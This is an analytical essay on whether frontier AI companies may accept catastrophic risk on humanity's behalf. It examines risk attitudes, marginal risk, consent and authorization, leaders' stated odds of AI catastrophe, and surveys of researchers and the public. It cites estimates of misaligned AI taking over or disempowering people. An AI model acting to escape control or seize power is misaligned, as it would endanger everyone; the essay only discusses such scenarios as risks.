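# Whether AI developers may accept catastrophic risk on everyone's behalf

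## Risk estimates, risk attitudes and the right to accept a risk

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some of their leaders and researchers think the technology could end in catastrophe. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Both men still work on the technology. Are such people more willing to take risks than the public? Either way, may they take this risk for everyone else?

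In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues that engineers may soon build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. He argues that such a system may pursue goals its makers did not intend, at people's expense, unless they also solve the problem of alignment, which is to make an AI system pursue the intended goals. Many in the field also fear misuse, for instance by terrorists who want help with a biological weapon.

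### Estimate, benefit, attitude, acceptance

Someone who estimates a 10 percent chance of disaster and keeps working may be a gambler, but those two facts do not establish it. Part of the difficulty is that "risk" is ambiguous. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* lists five technical senses, including an unwanted event, the cause of such an event and its probability. Someone who calls the risk from AI "unacceptable" could mean any of these.

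A risk estimate is how likely someone thinks a harm is. In AI the best-known kind is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though definitions and time spans vary. The Society for Risk Analysis glossary (2018) gives two ways to read a personal probability. A probability of 10 percent can mean that the person is as confident of the event as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is red, or that she would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 0.1 units, a ticket that pays one unit if the event occurs. The betting interpretation fits extinction poorly, because nobody would be left to collect the payment.

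The expected benefit is what a person thinks there is to gain and how likely they think the gain is. Risk attitude, or risk appetite, is how much weight someone gives to bad outcomes for given probabilities and stakes. Risk acceptance is the decision to go ahead knowing the risk.

Suppose a surgeon offers three patients the same operation. Without it, each will live another 20 years. With it, 95 patients in 100 recover and 5 die during surgery, and all three patients believe these figures. Anna expects 25 more years if she recovers. She decides by the average, which is 0.95 × 25 = 23.75 years with the operation, so she accepts. Ben also expects 25 years, but he gives more weight to an early death and decides as if its chance were 25 percent instead of 5. He therefore values the operation at 0.75 × 25 = 18.75 years and declines. Clara decides by the average, like Anna, but she expects only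 21 years if she recovers. Her average is 0.95 × 21 = 19.95 years, slightly less than 20, so she declines too.

Anna, Ben and Clara have the same estimate of the risk. Ben differs from Anna only in his attitude to risk, and Clara differs from her only in the benefit she expects. A nurse who knows only that Ben and Clara refused cannot tell which of them is the cautious one.

Psychologists have to ask separate questions to find out whether people differ in their attitudes to risk or in how large they think the risks and benefits are. *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale* presents a questionnaire in which people rate how likely they are to do various risky things and, in an optional second part, how large they think the risks and benefits are. The same distinction applies to AI. A researcher who expects AI to cure most diseases will accept odds that a pensioner who expects a better search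 engine refuses, even if their attitudes to risk are identical. The researcher may also have more to gain personally. Axios reported that Anthropic's coming stock-market listing could value the company at $2 trillion.

A person or body's acceptable-risk level is the highest probability of a given harm that they will accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this level the Faust parameter when the harm is extinction by AI. Regulators in other industries write such levels down. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites two examples. Under a US aviation rule, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Under a British nuclear rule, a plant is unacceptable if its yearly chance of killing a member of the public exceeds one in 10,000. Hubinger's 10 percent, spread evenly over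 ten years, is roughly 1 percent a year for every person alive, a hundred times the British limit. The comparison is crude, because nuclear engineers can draw on decades of plant records, while Hubinger is giving a personal judgement about something that has never happened.

It is also crude because people choose between options, and whether they take a risky one depends on the alternatives. For this reason, *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concluded that no single number can express the risk a society finds acceptable.

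### Total risk and marginal risk

Suppose an AI catastrophe is 20 percent likely if a company builds an AI system and 21 percent likely if it abstains, perhaps because less careful rivals would take its place. If the company builds, the total risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, and the marginal risk, the change due to its decision, is minus one percentage point. By building, the company would show that it prefers a 20 percent risk to a 21 percent risk, but not that it finds a 20 percent risk acceptable.

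A single developer can therefore sincerely say that the odds are appalling and that it should continue. The LessWrong essay *how reasonable is taking extinction risk* argues that if one lab stops, the others will probably build the same technology, since one lab has little power to pause AI worldwide. It adds that the lab could instead work on coordinating with the other capable actors, and notes that many arguments simply assume such coordination is infeasible.

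Suppose three companies are each deciding whether to build an advanced AI system. If all three build, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. If one drops out and the other two continue, it is 21 percent. If none builds, it is 2 percent. Each company can truthfully say that its own participation lowers the risk by one percentage point, even though the three together raise it by 18. Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar problem. They write that it is unclear whether a company's baseline should include the systems it expects from competitors, and that if it does, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Häggström counts "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the likely motives of AI companies, but insists that explaining behaviour does not excuse it.

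The marginal argument also depends on an estimate of the risk if the company stopped, which nobody can observe. If that risk were 5 percent instead of 21, the same company would be adding 15 percentage points. The company makes this estimate itself and has reasons to want it to be high. Koessler and colleagues recommend using marginal risk mainly for harms such as cyberattacks, which exist without AI but which AI makes worse. They contrast these with the "rogue AI" scenario, where AI creates the risk.

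Small marginal risks also accumulate. Häggström imagines a developer that considers a 2 percent chance of destroying the world acceptable for one new model. The same threshold would presumably apply to its next model and to each rival's models. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 35 such releases is 0.98^35, slightly under one half.

### The argument against the builders

Anna's risk estimate may be sound and her choice sensible, but neither gives her the right to consent on behalf of Ben, whose life is at risk. Risk imposition means exposing other people to a possible harm. Legitimacy means having the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others, as distinct from deciding well. *risky business* gives an example from pollution. People often propose a market in which polluters pay those who breathe their smoke, but who should pay whom depends on whether there is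 a right to clean air or a right to pollute. *Understanding Risk*, by a panel the US National Academies convened, makes the related complaint that experts framing a problem for official risk studies often leave out considerations such as fairness and rights, and disputes follow.

Critics of the frontier developers make an argument that has, when one lays it out, four steps:

1. The people who build frontier AI see a high risk of catastrophe.
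2. By continuing, they accept that risk.
3. The people exposed to it would not accept it.
4. Therefore the builders have no right to accept it for them.

A defender can attack any of these, and the attacks differ in kind.

AI developers' risk estimates may be weak evidence that they see a high risk. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10 percent "not unreasonable" and then said that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that p(doom) has no data behind it. Her article also shows how easily such estimates change in the retelling, since she quotes Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade" and a few lines later describes the world ending by 2030. Axios suggests that inside a lab 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Serazio (2026), in *AI "might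 kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that a warning of extinction also advertises the power of the product, which raises doubts about developers' sincerity.

Harford reports lower odds from a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown, and he worries more about who controls AI.

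These objections are not equally damaging. If the builders are insincere, the step fails, though they are then guilty of something else. If they are sincere and merely uncertain, it survives in a weaker form, because someone who cannot sensibly estimate a risk cannot sensibly give assurances about it either. The builders are also not alone in their worry. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of harm from AI. Even assuming that companies and governments take cost-effective precautions, the experts put the probability of catastrophe above 10 percent for five of these harms.

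A company can deny that it accepts the risk on everyone's behalf by arguing that its work adds little or nothing to the risk that would exist without it. This marginal-risk defence succeeds if the company's estimate of what would happen without it is honest and roughly right, and if the company has no realistic way to help bring about a joint halt. The answer also depends on a person's role in the company. An executive has taken the decision to build the systems, but a safety researcher who stays in order to make them less dangerous has not.

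**Would the public refuse?** Evidence that people who understood both the odds and the benefits would make the same choice as the developers would refute this claim. Evidence either way is hard to get. Fischhoff and colleagues warned in 1980 that people may have no settled preference on novel and complex questions, so the wording of a question can shape the answer. A refusal may also come from a higher risk estimate or a lower expected benefit, as Clara's did. The reason doesn't matter to the critic's argument, because the passenger is unwilling either way. But a refusal supports the claim that developers have a bigger appetite for risk only if it comes from a difference in appetite.

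The fact that AI developers impose a risk on people without asking doesn't by itself show that they have no right to, because people impose risks on one another all the time. Häggström observes that even crossing a street carries a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and nobody thinks pedestrians need permission to cross. The critic therefore has to explain when a risk is large enough, or unfair enough, to require permission. A defender could agree that the developers need permission and reply that they have it, for instance from a government.

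The conclusion could also be true if the steps before it are false. If the public would have accepted the risk, a company that never asked would have guessed correctly, but it is not obvious that a correct guess would give it the right to accept the risk for them.

### Four tests of legitimacy

What would give a developer the right? Philosophers and risk analysts have offered several answers, and four of them can serve as tests.

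The most direct test is whether the people exposed to the risk have consented to it. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, Häggström says, while the head of an AI company has asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the same charge against OpenAI and Anthropic over the chatbots they have already released. The test is demanding, because if everyone must agree, any one person can block development.

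A looser test is whether there are reasons that each person exposed could accept, even if nobody has asked them. An average gain for humanity may not be reason enough for someone who would bear the danger and see little of the benefit. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, comes close to this test, building on the legal idea of the "reasonable person". He holds that anyone judging a risk should also consider the technology's benefits and the views of everyone who may be exposed. A developer could pass this test without asking anyone, but it could also wrongly believe it had passed, since it is easy to imagine other people agreeing with you.

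Authorization moves the decision from the developer to a body that answers to the people exposed and can refuse permission. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set limits on risk, and better incentives, because the harm would fall on people outside the company. In the United States, TVW reports, President Trump has chosen a voluntary partnership, in which developers let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release, over a strict mandate for the whole industry. Companies may decline this screening, so it falls short of authorization. Even a strict American licence would come from a government that answers to Americans, while an AI catastrophe could kill people anywhere.

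Accountability means that the people harmed can make the decision-maker answer for it afterwards, through compensation, punishment or removal from the post. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* held developers and governments mainly responsible for preventing harm, while the public is more vulnerable to it. The same split is ordinary in aviation and medicine, but those industries have mechanisms that give the vulnerable some recourse. The study concludes that for AI these mechanisms are "nascent or absent". In the worst case, human extinction, no mechanism could help because no claimants or courts would remain. Developers can therefore be held accountable only for lesser harms and near misses, before the event that people fear most.

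## AI company leaders who give high odds of catastrophe and keep building

The critics' argument starts from what company leaders have said, so the exact wording of those statements matters. A percentage means little unless the reader knows which outcome the speaker meant, what period it covers, and what the speaker assumed companies and governments would do in that time.

### What the leaders have said

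Dario Amodei gave his best-known estimate in 2023, when he put the risk at 10 to 25 percent on a podcast hosted by the investor Logan Bartlett. Häggström cites this as the chance of "lights out for all of us", Sam Altman's phrase for the worst case. Amodei was describing a broader risk, that something would go catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, and he included misuse by people, organisations and states as well as failures of the AI itself. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which is vaguer still. He gave no time span for either figure.

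In September 2026 Dario Amodei gave a more specific warning in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Geek News Central's *They're Building Skynet!!* (2026), he wrote that without a slowdown a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He asked companies to slow down and spend the time on alignment. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him a day later complaining that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. None of these statements includes a level of risk at which he would stop building.

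Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems and then founded his own AI company, xAI, according to CursDeGuvernare's Romanian report *Elon Musk, interviu*. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* traces his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe back to March 2025 and reports that he repeated it to The Economist in July 2026. He seldom gives a timeframe, though in TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) the US senator Ted Cruz recalls Musk giving those odds over a span of 5 to 10 years.

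Musk has become more relaxed about the odds of catastrophe he gives. In July 2025 he said that even if AI proved bad for humanity, he would want to be there to see it (Hetzner, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, 2025). A year later he told The Economist that he had decided to "look on the bright side", according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. At a Los Angeles conference in September 2026, someone asked him whether everyone would die within ten years. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reports that he joked that we will all die some day anyway, but also warned that the risk would grow unless developers did more about safety.

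The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked Elon Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up. He said yes and added, "Let's say you can't do anything about it," according to *Elon Musk on AI*, an annotated account of the interview (Garcia, 2026). This is the closest he has come to naming an acceptable level of risk. But his addition assumes the passenger has no choice, and a rocket that explodes in flight mostly kills the people on board.

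Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been inconsistent about the risk. In a blog post of February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, as did Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. By that November he was saying he did not expect extinction. When a reporter pressed him for the odds in July 2026, he called them "very low" and refused to give a number or a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

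Six weeks later, Altman told Fortune that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade would be unacceptable. Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk "unacceptable"* (2026) quotes him extending this to lower odds: "Whether it's 10 or eight or six". His acceptable level of risk is therefore below 6 percent. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports him saying that OpenAI had not taken a 10 percent risk and would not. Shontell (2026), who interviewed him, summarises his view in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* as being that no gamble with humanity is OK, which would put the level at zero if he meant it literally.

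Altman also said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. If nobody can measure the risk, nobody can show whether a company has stayed below the 6 percent limit. A company can still treat the limit as exceeded until it has good reason to think otherwise, and OpenAI seems to have moved in that direction. According to OKDiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años): «Es inaceptable asumir un 10%* (2026), a Spanish report, Altman told Fortune that the company had paused training its most powerful models until it could make a case for their safety.

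Sundar Pichai, who heads Google, has discussed the risk without giving a number. In April 2023 he told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that the danger was humanity losing control of the technology it is developing. In June 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the underlying risk was pretty high, but that he was optimistic because the higher the danger looked, the harder people would work together to prevent it. This is a forecast about human cooperation as much as about AI, and anyone it reassures has less reason to make the effort it relies on.

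Axios reported in September 2026 that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, had joined the company's board and its safety committee. In a lecture that November, he said there was maybe a 20 percent chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally, according to *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026). He thought the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50 percent if developers took the fastest and easiest route.

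Other executives put the risk near zero. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. They may be wrong about the danger, but critics can't fairly accuse them of knowingly gambling with everyone's lives. The critics' argument therefore applies most strongly to the leaders who have been most open about the risk, which gives the others a reason to stay quiet.

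### Comparing the figures

| Speaker and date | Figure | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization, including through misuse | None given |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Musk, as Cruz recalls it | 10–20% | AI destroys humanity | 5 to 10 years |
| Altman, July 2026 | "Very low" | AI wipes out humanity | None given |
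| Christiano, November 2026 | About 20% | Death, enslavement or an end to normal life | 1 year |
| Christiano, November 2026 | "Coin flip" | AI takeover, if developers go as fast as they can | None given |

Amodei's 25 percent, the midpoint of Musk's range and Christiano's 20 percent average 20 percent, but that average is not the probability of any event. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* advises caution in comparing such numbers and flags a conflict of interest for anyone who leads or co-founded a frontier developer.

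Differences in what leaders count as a catastrophe can matter more than differences in the odds they give. Musk thinks humans will probably no longer be in charge of the world in ten years, but he does not regard this as a catastrophe because he expects "incredible abundance" to come with it. If a permanent loss of control counted as doom, his p(doom) would be above 50 percent. Mint's *Sam Bankman-Fried says AI has 25% chance of destroying humanity* reports that the 25 percent estimate from Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and an early investor in Anthropic, becomes anything from 20 to 60 percent depending on what counts as a catastrophe. One case he is unsure how to classify is a future in which people upload their brains and merge with AI.

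The estimates also cover different time spans. Given the span that Cruz recalls, Musk's figure could mean 10 percent over ten years, or about 1 percent a year, but it could also mean 20 percent over five years, or more than 4 percent a year. Christiano's 20 percent applies to a single year. If that yearly risk stayed the same for a decade, the chance of disaster would reach 89 percent, though he did not give that number. These conversions assume that the risk is spread evenly over time, whereas someone who expects a crisis when AI reaches a particular level of ability would place most of the risk in a few years.

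Some of the estimates are also conditional. Amodei's warning about the internet is about what could happen without a slowdown, and Christiano's 50/50 estimate is for development at full speed. A leader who gives a high conditional estimate and then helps bring about a slowdown has been consistent, even if the catastrophe never comes.

The statements support only the conclusion that Amodei and Musk both think a civilization-scale disaster is far more likely than any failure an aviation regulator would tolerate. Neither has said that the odds have improved.

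### Reasons for going on

The leaders' reasons for continuing mix claims about the odds, claims about what is worth risking and claims about what other companies would do.

These leaders most often cite AI's benefits. Altman thinks AI could eventually contribute to cures for all diseases, Amodei hopes for cures for major ones, and Musk talks of abundance for everyone. Evidence about AI can help estimate the odds of these benefits, but whether they are worth a 10 or 20 percent chance of extinction is a question about values that evidence cannot settle. Musk conflates the two questions. CursDeGuvernare reports him saying that even if there were a button to stop AI, people probably should not press it, because abundance is the most likely outcome. Häggström's taxi driver could defend jumping the bridge in the same way, since the most likely outcome, at 99 percent, is that everyone arrives five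 minutes early.

Leaders who justify building AI by its benefits also have to show that those benefits require the present speed. If a slower and safer route led to the same cures ten years later, the case for speed would rest on the lives saved in those ten years. Saving them is a serious consideration, but it is a much smaller benefit than the whole value of advanced AI, which the leaders usually describe.

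Altman has offered a different reason to keep building, based on concerns about power. OKDiario reports that in July 2026 he said he was terrified of a world in which people used real fears about AI to argue that only a small group should have it. This is a reasonable claim about values, but it is more about who should have access to AI than about how fast companies should make it more capable.

Another common reason is that someone else would build the technology anyway. Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", and Musk told The Economist that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to. These claims about other companies and governments bear only on how much risk a company adds by building it too.

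The leaders weakened this reason in September 2026. Amodei called for companies and governments to slow down together, Altman agreed, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk also suggested that leading developers test one another's models before release, and thought China might agree to this, according to Cumhuriyet. People who think a joint slowdown is possible can still argue that slowing down alone would be pointless, but not that nothing they do makes a difference.

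Company leaders who claim to be the safer pair of hands are saying that rivals would be more reckless and that their own company would have better odds of avoiding catastrophe. This claim has a long history in the industry. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. Distrust of DeepMind helped produce OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then produced Anthropic and xAI, with each new company adding a competitor. Garcia reports that Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, admitted in the July interview that such efforts had accelerated AI, which he had not intended.

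His admission doesn't refute the argument, because nobody knows how carefully Google would have behaved without competitors. But several companies were founded in the belief that they would be the safest, and at most one of them can be right. Geoffrey Hinton is unconvinced by the version of the argument in which Anthropic must keep building in case China gets there first. In Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he asks whether one should work for the more careful company in the hope that it wins or just try to slow everyone down, and favours slowing down.

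Leaders rarely mention money as a reason to keep building, though Häggström lists company and market incentives among the likely motives. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because of safety concerns, and that he would be happy to apologise to investors for a decision against their financial interest. Anthropic, however, went ahead with its listing. Channel 4 News reports that it has yet to make a net profit and has committed to spending $1 trillion on infrastructure, which gives it a strong incentive to keep selling better models.

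### Who ends up building

Even if every leader is sincere, the people who build frontier AI may be an unrepresentative sample of humanity, because they chose the work. Suppose 900 equally skilled researchers are thinking of joining a frontier developer. A third put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent, a third at 10 percent and a third at 30 percent. Within each group, a third would accept a risk of up to 2 percent, a third up to 15 percent and a third up to 40 percent. Each researcher joins if her estimate is below her limit.

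All 300 researchers who estimate the risk at 1 percent join, along with 200 of those who estimate it at 10 percent and 100 of those who estimate it at 30 percent. The average estimate among the 600 who join is just under 9 percent, compared with nearly 14 percent among all 900. Half of those who join would accept a 40 percent risk, compared with a third of all 900. Everyone who estimates the risk at 30 percent and still joins comes from this most tolerant group.

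The example assumes that each researcher looks only at the total risk. If that were true, critics would be right to conclude that a builder who gives high odds of catastrophe is unusually willing to take risks. But a researcher who thinks she can reduce the risk from inside has more reason to join the higher her estimate is. Christiano may be one such researcher. Wilkins compares him to a version of the engineer in *Terminator 2* who learns what his work will lead to and goes to the office anyway, but Christiano had just joined the safety committee and may see his job as preventing the catastrophe.

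Resignations filter people in the same way. Joe Benton, who worked on a safety team at Anthropic, resigned on 11 September 2026 and wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies cannot escape a race to build superintelligence, according to Geek News Central. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had left a few days earlier. When people like these leave, those who remain are on average more comfortable with the work or more hopeful about changing it from inside. Two resignations show that this happens, but not how large the effect is.

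If 100 people had the means to start a frontier AI company and 95 of them thought it too dangerous, the other five could still each start one. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member tends to decide for everyone.

Experiments with entrepreneurs give only limited support to the idea that founders are also natural gamblers. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016) compared entrepreneurs with managers and employees, 2,288 people in all. The entrepreneurs described themselves as less averse to risk than the others did. When they made choices with money at stake, however, their attitudes to risk and unknown odds were not distinctive, though they were less troubled by the prospect of a loss. *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty*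 (Holm, Opper and Nee, 2013) compared 700 chief executives in the Yangzi delta region of China with 200 other people. The executives were no keener on ordinary gambles, but they were more willing to take chances that depended on other people, such as competing or trusting someone.

Overconfidence may matter more than a taste for gambling. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) had participants decide whether to enter a market that could reward only some of them. More people entered when success depended on their own skill than when it depended on chance. The effect was stronger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have overlooked that their competitors were confident too, even though they knew those competitors had volunteered on the same terms.

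This last result fits the AI industry fairly well. Each founder of a new, supposedly safer company was betting on his own skill against rivals who had made the same bet. The findings on losses apply less well, because a business owner in these studies risks his own money, often a modest sum, whereas an AI developer's worst case falls on everyone. Someone who can bear losing his savings may be as horrified as anyone else by the thought of killing his neighbours. The samples also consist of ordinary business people, who may have little in common with the few founders of frontier AI companies, and less with the researchers those founders hire.

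In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen tested Bankman-Fried's attitude to gambling with humanity by asking whether he would repeatedly play a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of losing everything. Bankman-Fried quibbled about the details but was willing to play. Cowen pointed out that repeated play would almost certainly end in nothing, and Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead end in something enormously valuable. Bankman-Fried financed a frontier developer but never ran one, so his answer isn't evidence of what Amodei or Altman would choose. It does show that people with extreme attitudes to risk can help start these companies.

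### Does going on mean accepting the odds?

A company that stops building AI removes only the risk it adds, so a leader's decision to continue doesn't show that he accepts the total risk. That depends on what he would do if he could end the risk for everyone. IBTimes UK nonetheless reported in a headline that Musk "accepts" a 20 percent chance of annihilation, and critics draw the same inference about Amodei, who puts the odds of catastrophe at 25 percent and keeps building.

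Musk has answered that question. He said that people probably should not press his imaginary stop button. The button would halt every developer, so he could not justify his answer by pointing to his rivals. By his own estimates, he prefers a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, with abundance the more likely result, to a world without further AI, so the inference holds in his case. He said "probably" in a casual setting, so his answer calls for some caution, and he later endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. But someone can support slowing down and still oppose stopping, so he has not taken back his answer.

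Amodei has asked for a joint slowdown, which suggests that he would choose lower odds of catastrophe if other developers would cooperate. It is therefore unfair to call him content with the 25 percent odds he gives. He does accept whatever risk his own company, Anthropic, adds, and a critic may ask why he has raised so much money to build more powerful systems when he thinks catastrophe is that likely. He could reply that a company without money has no influence over how other developers behave. Whether that reply is good enough depends on how much Anthropic speeds up the race, which he is in a poor position to judge impartially.

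The inference fails for Altman because he gives no high figure and says he would not accept one. His difficulty is that his colleague Christiano puts the risk at 20 percent within a year, twice what Altman called unacceptable for the rest of the decade. Altman may think Christiano is wrong. He could also say that the 20 percent covers every developer in the world and that OpenAI is responsible for only part of it, in which case his limit would apply to each company separately. But five companies that each ran an independent 5 percent risk would together expose the world to a risk of about 23 percent.

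## What surveys show about AI researchers and the public

Statements by a few company leaders cannot show whether people who build AI are more willing to take risks than everyone else. Surveys reach thousands of researchers and members of the public, but the questions are about how likely a catastrophe is, what good AI will do, or whether its development should slow down. Comparing the two groups' attitudes to risk requires asking each for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for the same benefit.

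A poll on slowing down AI is no substitute for asking that question, because it records what people chose but not why.

### How likely people think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 replied. Katja Grace, who led the work, explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high odds.

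The other researchers answered one of two variants. One added a limit of 100 years, and the median answer was also 5 percent. The other asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10 percent. The medians are inconsistent, because a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is one kind of AI catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. AI Impacts assigned the variants at random, so the wording probably caused the difference.

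AI Impacts published the fourth edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, the group invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was now 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all three variants, 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

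The median doubled to 10 percent between the two editions, but this overstates how much opinion changed. Only 51 percent of the answers were 10 percent or higher, so the median would have been below 10 percent if two more researchers in every hundred had given a lower figure. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

Other expert estimates look more alarming because they cover less severe events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 experts judged that 18 of the 24 kinds of harm each have more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as usual. But a catastrophe in that study can mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and a single severe hurricane can cause a loss that large.

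In June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults to estimate, as a percentage, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their answers varied widely. The mean was 26 percent and the median 15 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent, and the organisation estimated that 13 percent of Americans would choose exactly zero. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey that offered words instead of percentages, about 66 percent called extinction "not at all likely".

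SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53 percent of 1,770 US adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Americans may have become more worried since 2023, but the pollsters used different questions and answer scales, so the 2023 and 2025 results do not establish a trend.

In 2023 the American public's median risk estimate was three times the researchers' median. The public was also asked a narrower question, covering only extinction and only the period to 2100, which should have lowered its estimates. Taken at face value, these results mean the typical American saw more danger from AI than the typical AI researcher did. Leaders such as Amodei and Musk, who put the risk at 10 to 25 percent, are closer to the American public than to the typical researcher of 2023, so if they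 are more willing than the public to go ahead, it is not because they think the risk is lower.

### Critics of the surveys and their answers

Several AI researchers think AI Impacts' figures are too high. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He objected that many questions took the viewpoint of people who fear extinction, and that some told respondents to assume machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Other critics noted that AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat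 to humanity's existence.

Grace mainly replies that worried researchers were not especially likely to answer the survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which gave them no special reason to accept. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished, so few can have quit in disgust when extinction came up. The researchers who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This last point is the most persuasive, since people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to join a survey to campaign about it. On the funders, Grace says that money for the survey was easy to find and that much of it went to paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias.

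Van Erven's objection, which these points do not address, is that a researcher who has hardly thought about extinction and types "5" may mean only that it seems unlikely. Grace discusses a 2023 experiment in which people first read examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance that lightning kills someone, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A shift of that size would turn 5 percent into roughly one in 20 million. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that people who have thought a lot about advanced AI give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who have not. She also concedes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. She thinks the survey is useful chiefly because it shows that people were wrong to claim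 that nobody in the field was worried.

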